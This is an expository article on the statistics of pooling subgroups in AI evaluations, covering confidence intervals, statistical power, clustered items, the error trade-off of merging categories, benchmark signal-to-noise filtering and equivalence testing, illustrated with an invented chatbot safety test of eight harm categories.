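# Pooling subgroups in AI evaluations: statistical power and hidden safety differences

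## Why evaluators combine subgroups, and the three ways to do it

In an AI evaluation, evaluators give an AI system a set of tasks or prompts, called items, and score its answers. When each score is a yes or no (correct or incorrect, safe or unsafe), the result is a rate, such as the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer. Evaluators usually also want the rate for subgroups of items, such as those for each kind of harm or each language. A test with hundreds of items can still have only a handful in a given subgroup, too few to estimate the rate reliably. Pooling means using several subgroups' data together to get estimates that none of them could support alone.

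A subgroup's rate on a test is an estimate of its true rate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider set of similar questions). A release decision depends on performance across the wider set, because users of a released chatbot will not type in the test prompts. For that decision, a subgroup's true rate is its rate over all the similar items that the evaluators might have used.

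### Disaggregated evaluation and its small groups

In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) gave the name "disaggregated evaluation" to assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. In their example, a data set has 90 points from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A right and every B wrong scores 90%, which hides its complete failure on group B. They also noted that an evaluation meant to give conclusive evidence about people who will use a system needs enough data on every group, which is hard to get when there are many groups.

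*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly data run out, using a hospital example. Of 5,000 diabetes patients, 2,689 are female. Of those, 620 are over 80, and of those, six are Hispanic. Dividing the patients by gender, age and race or ethnicity makes 32 groups, eight of which have fewer than ten patients. Herlihy and colleagues observe that evaluators tend to leave such groups out or merge them into a catch-all such as "other". Merging them is already a crude form of pooling, because the groups in "other" may have nothing in common except being small.

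Tests of language models have the same trouble. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that FrontierMath spreads about 300 research-level mathematics problems over 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that work on AI measurement, advises evaluators to measure the sub-components of a capability separately, but also notes that the number of items affects statistical power. These two considerations conflict on a fixed budget, because every extra subgroup leaves fewer items for the others.

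### Eight categories of fifty prompts

In an invented example, a developer tests a chatbot on 400 harmful requests, 50 in each of eight harm categories, and a grader marks each answer safe or unsafe. Categories 1 to 8 have 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 1, 7 and 10 unsafe answers, for a total of 28, or 7%. The developer will release the chatbot only if no category's true unsafe rate exceeds 12%. We assume the prompts are independent, though in real tests they often aren't.

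Category 8 shows 10 unsafe answers in 50, a rate of 20%. If the developer wrote 50 fresh prompts of the same kind and ran the test again, the count would probably come out a little different. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation (formally, the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated draws of items). For a proportion p from n independent items it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

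The standard error for category 8 is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The usual interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which Miller (2024) recommends for language-model tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For category 8, the interval runs from about 9% to 31%.

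Pooling saves money because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of n. To halve the interval, the developer needs four times as many items. In category 8, 200 prompts would cut the standard error from 5.7 points to 2.8, and doing the same in all eight categories would take 1,600 prompts instead of 400. Items cost money to run, and often more to grade. Running a single model through HELM, a large benchmark suite, can cost $9,337, according to a figure cited in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026). Merging the eight categories gives the developer 400 items at no extra cost, and the standard error of the merged rate is only 1.3 points.

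The plus-or-minus recipe has a defect that matters for small subgroups. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent items follow a bell curve, and 50 items with one failure are not many. For category 2, with its single unsafe answer, the recipe gives an interval that starts at −1.9%, an impossible rate. With no unsafe answers at all it would give an interval of zero width, as if the developer had proved the category perfectly safe. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the truth. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals of this kind did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for z = 1.96 is

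[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The quarrel with Miller is narrower than the two titles suggest, since he offers the bell-curve recipe for tests with a large number of questions and Bowyer and colleagues accept it there. Subgroups are where it goes wrong. Wilson intervals for the invented data look like this:

| Category | Unsafe answers | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
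| 1 | 2 of 50 | 4% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| 2 | 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| 3 | 3 of 50 | 6% | 2.1% to 16.2% |
| 4 | 2 of 50 | 4% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| 5 | 2 of 50 | 4% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| 6 | 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| 7 | 7 of 50 | 14% | 7.0% to 26.2% |
| 8 | 10 of 50 | 20% | 11.2% to 33.0% |
| All | 28 of 400 | 7% | 4.9% to 9.9% |

The table is discouraging if the limit is 12%. Only categories 2 and 6 have intervals entirely below the limit, and no category, not even category 8, has an interval entirely above it.

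### Power

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. Suppose the developer will declare a category over the 12% limit only if a category with a true rate of exactly 12% would produce that many or more unsafe answers less than 5% of the time. With 50 prompts, this requires at least 11 unsafe answers. A category whose true rate is 20% reaches 11 in only about 42% of tests, so the developer would miss it more often than not. With 200 prompts, the power rises to about 90%.

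Subgroups are often too small for adequate power. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of clinical AI, reports adequate power in only 57 of the 156 subgroups for which a required sample size could be computed. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. In his worked example, detecting a 3-point difference in overall score 80% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms, takes about 969 independent questions. An evaluator who wanted the same assurance in each of eight categories would need about that many questions in each.

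### When 50 prompts are fewer than 50

All of this arithmetic counts independent items. Many tests draw their items in clusters: several questions about one passage, or one question in many translations. A model that misreads the passage will tend to get all of its questions wrong, so the second and third questions add less information than the first. Miller handles this with clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. Write s_i for the score on item i and s̄ for the average score. Then

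SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items from the same cluster. If items in a cluster tend to succeed and fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the sum is near zero and nothing changes. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the ordinary one. Since precision goes with the square root of n, the 9,622 questions were worth roughly a thousand independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction was only 10%.

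The design effect, a shortcut from survey sampling, is handier for planning. With m items from each source, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each of its grade-school maths templates. Over repeated draws, the standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 different templates and 9.2 points for 100 problems from ten templates. In the ten-template case, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the target score only about half the time. With Qiu's estimated ρ of 0.74, the design effect is 7.7, so the 100 problems count as about 13 independent ones. The measured increase in variance was somewhat larger, because drawing a large share of a limited pool of templates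 makes the 100-template scores unusually steady. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software repositories, ρ was only about 0.04. Because ρ varies this much between tests, evaluators have to estimate it for the one they are using.

If the developer in the invented case had written category 8 as five scenarios with ten rewordings each, a ρ of 0.5 would make its 50 prompts equivalent to about nine independent prompts. All ten unsafe answers might then come from a single scenario.

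### No pooling, complete pooling, partial pooling

The table's first eight rows are an example of no pooling, which estimates each subgroup from its own data alone. Category 8 therefore has an estimated unsafe rate of 20%, with a large margin of error.

Complete pooling treats several subgroups as one and gives them a single estimate, as in the table's last row. Category 8 then has an unsafe rate of 7%, the same as every other category. An evaluator can also completely pool a smaller set, such as categories 1 to 6, which together had 11 unsafe answers in 300, or 3.7%. Merging just those six looks much less risky than merging all eight, but looking at the data isn't a good enough reason to merge them. Evaluators have formal checks for this, such as equivalence tests.

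Partial pooling moves each subgroup's estimate toward a shared value, by an amount that depends on the subgroup's own data and on how much the subgroups vary. It puts the estimate for category 8 between 7% and 20%, closer to 20% if the categories seem to differ a lot. Evaluators usually do this with a hierarchical model, which estimates the subgroups' rates and how much those rates vary at the same time. The three approaches form a continuum. Herlihy and colleagues use a method with one adjustable parameter, which ranges from separate estimates at one extreme to one constant for all groups at the other. In their hospital data, the error was smallest at a setting in between.

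Category 8's 50 prompts are the only direct evidence about it, but there is still a reason to adjust its figure. An evaluator with eight noisy estimates naturally looks at the worst, and the worst of eight is partly the result of bad luck. If every category had a true rate of 7%, there would be about a 38% chance that at least one showed seven or more unsafe answers, as category 7 does, and about a 2% chance that at least one showed ten or more, as category 8 does. An estimate that also uses data from the other categories corrects for some of this luck. It can also hide a real problem, and the evaluator can't tell from the 50 prompts alone which has happened.

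### The average and the worst category

Much of the confusion about pooling comes from conflating two questions: what the average unsafe rate is, and whether any category is unacceptable. Complete pooling answers the first question well. The merged interval runs from 4.9% to 9.9%, much narrower than the interval for any category with a similar rate, and the developer could fairly report that about 7% of requests in this mix get an unsafe answer.

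The release rule depends on the second question, and the merged figure is nearly useless for answering it. The whole interval lies below the 12% limit, but the developer would have got the same 28 in 400, and the same interval, if all 28 unsafe answers had fallen in category 8, at a rate of 56%.

Unlike a category's own rate, the average also depends on the mix of requests. The test gives every category equal weight. If category 8 made up only 2% of real harmful requests, and the other seven shared the rest equally, the observed rates would imply an average of about 5.4%. The chatbot would look safer, but a user asking about category 8 would face the same risk as before. A random sample of 400 real harmful requests would contain only about eight from that category. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) lists among the open problems of evaluation that small subgroups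 may bear harms that random testing rarely detects.

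## When combining subgroups reduces error and when it adds error

An estimate's variance, the square of its standard error, measures the error due to chance. Its bias is the distance between its long-run average and the true rate, and more prompts of the same kind won't reduce it. Merging two categories lowers the variance because the estimate uses more prompts, but it adds bias because the merged rate settles between the two true rates. Statisticians usually weigh the two by the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true rate and equals the squared bias plus the variance.

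### Two categories of equal size

Let categories A and B have true unsafe rates that differ by a gap δ, with n independent prompts in each. If the rates are fairly close, a single answer has about the same variance in both, σ² = p(1 − p). Estimating A from its own prompts involves no bias, so

MSE_separate = σ²/n.

The merged estimate is the average of the two observed rates. In the long run it falls halfway between the true rates, so it misses A's rate by δ/2, but it rests on 2n prompts:

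MSE_merged = δ²/4 + σ²/2n.

Merging wins when the second expression is smaller than the first, which rearranges to

|δ| < √(2σ²/n).

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates, so merging lowers the mean squared error only if the true gap is smaller than that standard error. At the developer's overall rate of 7%, σ² is 0.0651, and with 50 prompts per category the break-even gap is 5.1 percentage points.

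The square root of the mean squared error is easier to read, because it is in percentage points. For an average rate of 7% it comes to:

| True gap | Separate, 50 prompts each | Merged, 50 each | Separate, 200 each | Merged, 200 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 2 points | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 points | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 8 points | 3.6 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
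| 12 points | 3.6 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 6.1 |

When the two categories are identical, merging them cuts the typical error by 29%. That is the most it can help, while the error it adds keeps growing with the gap between the categories. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the break-even gap to about 2.6 points, so merging can reduce error in a small pilot but increase it in the full test.

The derivation relies on equal variances, a poor assumption when one rate is near zero. With σ_A² + σ_B² in place of 2σ², the rule still holds exactly for the total error over both categories, but not for each category separately. Suppose the true rates are 2% and 7%. Merging reduces the typical error for the riskier category from 3.6 points to 3.2, but raises it for the safer one from 2.0 to 3.2, because it replaces a fairly precise estimate with a biased one.

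A more serious problem is that the rule allows merging across larger gaps as the data get worse. If repeated rewordings left each category with the equivalent of nine independent prompts, the break-even gap at a 7% rate would be 12 points. Merging a category with a true rate of 15% and one with a true rate of 4% would then reduce the typical error for the 15% category from about 12 points to 9. But the merged rate would average 9.5%, below the developer's 12% limit, even though the 15% category exceeds it. Mean squared error counts underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally, but a developer deciding on a release has good reason to treat underestimates as worse.

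The developer also doesn't know δ. It is hard to estimate well enough to apply the rule, because the observed gap between two categories has a standard error equal to the break-even gap.

### When one group is smaller

Merging items outright weights each group by its share of them. With n_A and n_B prompts, N in total and δ = p_B − p_A, the merged rate has a variance of σ²/N and these biases:

bias for A = (n_B/N) δ

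bias for B = −(n_A/N) δ.

Comparing A's merged error with σ²/n_A gives the condition

|δ| < √(σ²/n_A + σ²/n_B),

and the same calculation for B gives the same condition. The right-hand side is again the standard error of the difference. So, with equal variances, the two groups always agree on whether merging helps, however unequal their sizes. They differ greatly in how much it helps or hurts. If A is a seventh of B's size, its bias is seven times as large.

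Category 8 and the other seven categories have these proportions, with 50 prompts and 350. If their observed rates of 20% and 5.1% are the true ones, the merged rate of 7% is 13 points too low for category 8 and less than 2 points too high for the rest. Merging adds error when the gap between the true rates exceeds about 4 points, and here the gap is nearly 15. In the 90-and-10 example from Barocas and colleagues, the merged accuracy of 90% is 10 points too low for the large group and 90 points too high for the small one.

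The small group also has the most to gain from merging. If all eight categories had a true rate of 7%, merging would cut the standard error for category 8 from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3, while the standard error for the other seven combined would barely change. Merging is therefore most tempting for the small group, where a wrong merger also does the most damage. Checking the merged figure against the bulk of the data won't reveal the error, because the figure is nearly right for those categories.

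### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know whether a new version of a model is safer than the old one. Merging categories can make the difference between the two versions easier or harder to detect.

Let d be the true improvement in a category and s the standard error of its estimate. Their ratio, z = d/s, is the z-score, a signal-to-noise ratio for the comparison. By convention, an observed z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as statistically significant at the 5% level. If two categories have independent estimates with the same standard error, the average improvement is (d₁ + d₂)/2 and its standard error is s/√2, so the pooled z-score is

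z = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

This exceeds z₁ only if z₂ is greater than (√2 − 1)z₁, so adding a second category helps only if its improvement is more than about 41% of the first one's.

Suppose the new version cuts the unsafe rate in one category from 20% to 10%, and the developer tests each version on a separate set of 50 prompts. The standard error of the difference is 7.1 points and the z-score is 1.41, which is not statistically significant. Adding a second category with the same 10-point improvement and standard error raises the pooled z-score to 2.0. If the second category improved by only 4.1 points, the pooled z-score would stay at 1.41, so the extra prompts would not make the result more significant. If the second category did not improve at all, the pooled z-score would fall to 1.0.

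The requirement gets somewhat stricter as an evaluator pools more categories. An evaluator who has pooled k categories gains from adding another only if its z-score is more than √(k(k + 1)) − k times the average z-score of the first k. This factor is 0.41 for one category and 0.48 for seven, and it approaches 0.5 as k grows.

Averaging across categories is most likely to hide a harm confined to one of them. If the new version is worse in category 8 by three standard errors and unchanged in the other seven, a test on category 8 alone, at the usual 5% level, would detect the change about 85% of the time. In the eight-category average, which uses eight times as many prompts, the expected z-score drops to 3/√8, or 1.06, and the chance of detecting the change drops to about 19%.

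Pooling can also reduce statistical power when standard errors differ between categories. Many benchmarks average their subtask scores with equal weight, regardless of subtask size. A subtask with a quarter as many items as another has about twice the standard error. Averaging the two lowers the z-score by 11% compared with using the larger subtask alone, even if both show the same improvement. When the effects are equal, adding the smaller subtask lowers the z-score if its standard error is more than √3 (about 1.7) times the larger one's. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance avoids this loss, but categories where nothing changed can still dilute the effect.

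Effects in opposite directions cancel when subgroups are pooled. If the new version lowers one category from 20% to 10% and raises another from 10% to 20%, the average is 15% before and after, and the pooled z-score is zero. Testing more prompts would only make the developer more confident that the average hasn't changed. Such mixed results are not unusual. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that model rankings vary substantially by subject within MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

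### Signal and noise in benchmarks

If adding a weak or noisy category can spoil a comparison, then removing one should improve it. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, mostly at the research institute Ai2, tested this on language-model benchmarks in *Signal and Noise* (2025). Training a large model is expensive, so developers like Ai2 train small models on several candidate data sets and use the data set that scores best to train the large model. This works only if the benchmark would rank large models trained on those data sets in the same order as the small ones.

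Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy as the share of pairs for which the two orders agree. With 25 candidate data sets there are 300 pairs, and guessing would get about half of them right. To predict which benchmarks do well, they use three quantities:

signal = max |m_j − m_k| / m̄

noise = SD(last n checkpoints of one model) / mean of those checkpoints

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise.

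In the formula for signal, m_j and m_k are the benchmark scores of two models trained with similar amounts of computation, and m̄ is the average score of all such models. The signal is therefore the gap between the best and the worst, relative to the average. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and SD is the standard deviation. (The printed formula for noise appears to put the mean under the square root, but the definition in words and the appendix both support the version here.)

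This noise comes from slight changes in the model as its training ends, with the questions held fixed, whereas the noise in the previous calculations came from the choice of prompts. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the scores of the last 30 checkpoints of a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) ranged over 1.7 percentage points. Heineman and colleagues tested whether this variation could stand in for other kinds of training noise by training ten models with different random starting values and ten with the training data in different orders. Benchmarks that were noisy in one respect tended to be noisy in the others, and measuring the noise from the last checkpoints takes by far the least compute.

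The benchmarks' signal-to-noise ratios differed widely. For models of about 1.5 billion parameters, MMLU had a signal of 0.139 and a noise of 0.010, for a ratio of about 14.5. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, separated the models almost as well, with a signal of 0.116, but its noise was 0.024, so its ratio was only 4.9.

The study used 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and models from 60 million to 32 billion parameters. Heineman and colleagues report 375 models in their abstract and 465 in the body. For the main test, they used models of 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy (R = 0.791), accounting for about 63% of its variation. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated with decision accuracy.

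The correlation is probably slightly inflated, because Heineman and colleagues compared more than 20 measures of how spread out the scores were and chose the one that best predicted decision accuracy. Several simple alternatives, such as the relative standard deviation, did nearly as well, so the general finding doesn't depend on that choice. A few of the more elaborate measures had almost no predictive value.

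Pooling also made one of their comparisons worse. When they used 150-million-parameter models to predict the ranking of billion-parameter models, they ordered 77% of pairs correctly using the average over all 30 tasks, 89% using MMLU alone, and 93% using ARC Easy, a simpler set of science questions.

Having more questions did not make up for poor ones. A random sample of 1,000 ARC Easy questions gave better decision accuracy than MMLU, which has more than ten times as many. Even 300 ARC Easy questions had less checkpoint noise than the full AutoBencher set, about 30,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles. Merging subgroups adds questions, but this does little to reduce noise that comes from the model's training.

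### Choosing subtasks by the ratio

Heineman and colleagues then computed the signal-to-noise ratio for every subtask of MMLU and AutoBencher. They added subtasks one at a time, starting with the highest ratio, and compared the result with adding them in random order. The top 16 of MMLU's 57 subtasks together had a better ratio than the full set, and using only those 16 raised decision accuracy by 2.6%. For AutoBencher, the top six subtasks had a better ratio than the full set, and decision accuracy rose by 5%. Ai2's summary of the work, *Signal and Noise*, reports that filtering MMLU also reduced error by 32% when forecasting a large model's score from those of small models.

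These gains are modest, and 16 and 6 are favourable choices of subset size, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other models. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of bad questions. An earlier audit found 20 MMLU subtasks in which at least 5% of the items had errors, and ten of these were among the 20 subtasks with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected there by chance, which weakens the evidence.

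The filter is sensible for choosing between training data sets, because a subtask on which every candidate scores the same doesn't help with the choice, however important its subject. In a safety test, this is a serious defect, because the filter can drop a category in which every version is unsafe. Suppose the developer compares three versions of the chatbot, and the noise is one percentage point in every category. The versions have unsafe rates of 19%, 20% and 21% in category 8, a spread of 2 points, and 2%, 6% and 10% in category 3, a spread of 8 points. The signal-to-noise ratios are about 2 and 8 (the averages in the formula roughly cancel if the score is the share of safe answers). A filter that keeps high-ratio categories would keep category 3, where all three versions are within the 12% limit, and drop category 8, where they all exceed it.

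This does little harm if a developer has already decided to release one of the three, but it hides the main reason against release from a developer who is still deciding whether to release any of them.

The filter would also tend to discard categories that every current model passes. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text, the ratio fell from 39.8 for models of about 1.5 billion parameters to 8.2 for models of about 32 billion, because the larger models' scores were closer together while the noise hardly changed. In a safety test, a category with no failures is still worth keeping because a later version might start to fail it. Categories can also become more useful with scale. On Minerva MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, the ratio rose from 0.9 at the 1.5-billion scale to 4.5 at the 7-billion scale. A subset chosen on small models may therefore be wrong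 for large models, even for the filter's intended purpose.

None of the 30 benchmarks measured safety, and Heineman and colleagues make claims only about ranking models and forecasting scores. It would be a mistake to use their method for a release decision just because it makes an average look more reliable.

Another of their methods raises the ratio without removing any subtask. They measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. On MBPP, a coding test, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8, and decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks. A finer score like this is attractive for small subgroups because it gets more information from each item and leaves the groups intact. But harmful requests seldom have one correct answer, so safety tests would need a different fine-grained score.

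### How far short real subgroups fall

The subgroups we would like to keep separate can be a twentieth of the size evaluators need, or smaller. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) built an audit for finding unequal error rates in clinical prediction models and tested it on synthetic patients with 16 diseases. They divided the patients into 78 groups, using 15 characteristics, such as race, income and insurance, and three combinations of them. In the held-out data, the median group had 308 patients, 54 groups had fewer than 500, and the smallest combined group, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

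They measure unfairness by the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of two gaps between groups: the gap in the share of sick patients whom the model catches, and the gap in the share of healthy patients whom it wrongly flags. In a simulation, they estimated the power to detect a difference of 5 percentage points:

| Patients per group | Power | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
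| 500 | 9% | 6.5 points |
| 1,000 | 15% | 4.6 points |
| 2,000 | 26% | 3.2 points |
| 4,000 | 45% | 2.3 points |
| 8,000 | 73% | 1.6 points |
| 12,000 | 88% | 1.3 points |

Their text gives roughly 8,000 patients per group as the requirement for 80% power, but their table shows only 73% power at that size. Interpolating between the table's last two rows gives a requirement closer to 9,500 per group.

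The last column is harder to reconcile with the others. By the usual definition, which Roy and colleagues use elsewhere, a test has an 80% chance of detecting the smallest detectable difference. With 1,000 patients per group, the table lists that difference as 4.6 points, yet it lists only 15% power to detect a larger difference of 5 points. The two columns can't both describe the same test. One possible reason is that only sick patients count toward the catch rate, so a group of 1,000 may include just a few hundred useful cases. Accounting for this in only one column would produce a mismatch in this direction.

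If the table is extended to the median group of 308, its last column implies that the audit could detect a difference of about 8 points, while its power column implies about 28. Because of this discrepancy, the figure of 8,000 is best treated as a rough order of magnitude. No group in the benchmark was large enough to meet it under either column.

Roy and colleagues did find a good use for detectable differences when they calculated one for each characteristic. They used the formula

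MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) √(2p(1 − p) / n⁺),

where MDE is the minimum detectable effect, p is a reference rate of 0.30, and n⁺ is the number of sick patients in the smallest group. Dividing the observed difference by the MDE gives another signal-to-noise ratio. The raw differences were a mediocre guide to how often the audit found a statistically significant result, with a rank correlation of 0.56 across the 15 characteristics. Using the ratio instead raised it to 0.78.

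A large difference can be hard to detect when one of the groups is small. The difference between racial groups was 27 points, but the smallest of the five groups had only about nine sick patients, and the difference was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases. When patients were divided by food security into two large groups, the difference was smaller, 18.5 points, but significant for all 16.

The ratio works better for ranking characteristics than as a cutoff. Roy and colleagues call a characteristic underpowered if its ratio is below 1, as it is for 12 of the 15. But seven of those 12 reached significance for every disease, which would be unlikely if the tests were underpowered. The calculated MDEs are probably too high, perhaps because they depend entirely on the smallest group.

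Their caution about negative results is better supported. The difference between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease, but the minimum detectable effect for age was 33 points. An evaluator who merged the age groups because the audit found no significant difference would be mistaking a shortage of patients for evidence that the groups were alike.

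## Testing whether two subgroups are alike enough to merge

The lack of a significant difference between small subgroups is a poor reason to merge them. Yet evaluators who want to merge subgroups usually start by testing whether they differ, and merge them if the test finds no significant difference.

### The homogeneity test

A homogeneity test takes as its null hypothesis that all the subgroups have the same true rate. The usual version is Pearson's chi-square test. If the developer's eight harm categories shared a single rate, the best estimate of it would be the overall 7%, and the developer would expect 3.5 unsafe and 46.5 safe answers in each category of 50. The test statistic measures how far the real counts are from the expected ones:

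χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected,

where the sum runs over all 16 counts, safe and unsafe. For the eight categories it comes to 22.7. The test has seven degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of categories. If the rates were all the same, the statistic would average about 7 and would reach 22.7 in only about 0.2% of tests. The eight categories almost certainly don't share one rate. (The chi-square curve is an approximation, and a common rule of thumb asks for expected counts of at least five. The expected 3.5 falls short of that, but a p-value of 0.002 leaves some room for error.)

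Category 8 accounts for more than half of the chi-square of 22.7. The other seven categories alone give a chi-square of 10.5 on six degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.10, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. A developer who merged those seven because of this result would report a single unsafe rate of 5.1%, although category 7 had a rate of 14%.

For two small groups, Fisher's exact test avoids the chi-square approximation. Categories 1 and 7 had 2 and 7 unsafe answers out of 50 prompts each. Fisher's test adds up the probabilities of all the ways of dividing those nine unsafe answers between the two groups that are no more likely than the observed one. This gives a p-value of 0.16. The chi-square test, which is rough with counts this small, gives 0.08, so neither test finds a significant difference.

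### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "the same"

Suppose the true rates in categories 1 and 7 are exactly the observed ones, 4% and 14%. The standard error of the difference is

√((0.04 × 0.96 + 0.14 × 0.86) / 50) = 0.056,

or 5.6 percentage points, so the true gap of 10 points is 1.77 standard errors. By the normal approximation, the power to detect it is about 43%. Fisher's test is more cautious, and adding up the probabilities of all the pairs of counts that it would call significant gives a power of only about 26%. The developer would usually find no significant difference between a category within the 12% limit and a category above it. Even by the more generous calculation, 80% power would take about 125 prompts in each category.

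The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 21 points, so the data are compatible with no gap and with a gap of 20 points. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) say in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that reading such a result as "no difference" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. The mistake is particularly convenient for developers running an evaluation, because the fewer prompts they write, the more often the categories will seem fit to merge.

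### The equivalence test

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the two rates differ by at least a stated margin m, and the evaluator merges only if the data reject this. The standard procedure is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". The evaluator first fixes m, before seeing the data. One test then has the null hypothesis that the true gap is +m or more, and the other that it is −m or less. With an observed gap d and a standard error SE, the two test statistics are

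z₁ = (m − d)/SE and z₂ = (m + d)/SE.

If both exceed 1.645, the evaluator rejects both hypotheses at the 5% level and declares the groups equivalent within the margin.

Categories 1 and 4 each had two unsafe answers in 50, so the observed gap between them is zero, with a standard error of 3.9 points. With a margin of 5 points, both test statistics are 1.28, which is too low to pass the equivalence test. These data therefore don't establish that the two categories are equivalent, even though their observed rates are identical.

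The same test can be done with a confidence interval, which is easier to read. The groups count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −m and +m. For categories 1 and 4, the interval runs from −6.4 to 6.4 points, so it extends past both limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in its own tail.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) explains why running two tests doesn't raise the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence. The evaluator declares equivalence only if both tests reject, which can't happen more often than either test rejects alone. If the true gap is 5 points or more, the test against +5 wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time, so the evaluator wrongly declares equivalence at most 5% of the time.

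The bell-curve formula is unreliable when failures are rare. For categories 2 and 6, which had one unsafe answer each, it gives a 90% interval of ±4.6 points, which would pass. An interval built from the two categories' Wilson limits is ±6.7 points, so the pair fails. Using Wilson limits, the developer can't show that any two of the eight categories are within 5 points of each other.

A test of difference and a test of equivalence can both be non-significant, as they are for categories 1 and 4, and the data are then inconclusive. Both can also be significant. In one illustration by Tomek and colleagues, the heart rates of two groups differ detectably but by less than 3 beats per minute, which is too small to matter under the margin they chose.

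### What it costs to show that two categories are alike

Suppose two categories have the same true rate, near 7%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of showing that they are within 5 points of each other. The number of prompts needed in each is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2σ²/m² = 8.56 × 0.1302/0.0025 ≈ 446,

where σ² is again 0.0651, the variance of a single answer. The 1.282 appears because the observed gap can stray too far in either direction, which splits the 20% chance of failure into two tails of 10%.

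For eight categories, this means about 3,570 prompts instead of 400, and the calculation is optimistic because it assumes no gap. If the true rates differ by 2 points, only 3 points of the margin remain, and the developer needs about 895 prompts per category. With the original 50 per category, the 90% interval at these rates is about ±8.4 points, so it can't fit within a 5-point margin whatever the result. The narrowest margin that 50 prompts could support with 80% power is about 15 points, which is larger than the release limit.

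A developer with enough prompts for the equivalence test also has much less reason to merge. The break-even gap, above which merging adds error, falls from 5.1 points with 50 prompts per category to 1.7 points with 446. Two categories could therefore pass the equivalence test at 5 points and still be better estimated separately.

### Margins and sample sizes for compressed models

The most detailed recent work on this problem in AI evaluation concerns compressed language models, which developers shrink to make them cheaper to run, usually by storing their numbers less precisely. Developers often release these models with a claim of "negligible degradation". In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) treats this as a claim of equivalence and asks what evidence would support it.

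Singh audited 16 such claims from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None had a numerical margin set in advance. Ten were made in words alone, and the other six included a measured result, such as the percentage of the original score the compressed model had kept. None of the sources released the item-by-item results an outsider would need to rerun the comparison. Singh doesn't conclude that any claim is false, and he thinks several are very probably true.

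Singh's sample sizes are smaller than a comparison of two separate groups would require, because both models answer the same questions. What matters then is how often one model is right where the other is wrong. If this disagreement rate is p_d, his formula for the number of items is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p_d/m².

On MMLU, the median disagreement rate in the collected public records was 14%, and a 2-point margin requires 2,164 questions. Treating the two sets of answers as independent would raise this to 7,727. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the original 2,164 to 8,656. Difficulty matters much less than one might expect. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, needs only 749 questions for a 2-point margin because its median disagreement rate is about 5%.

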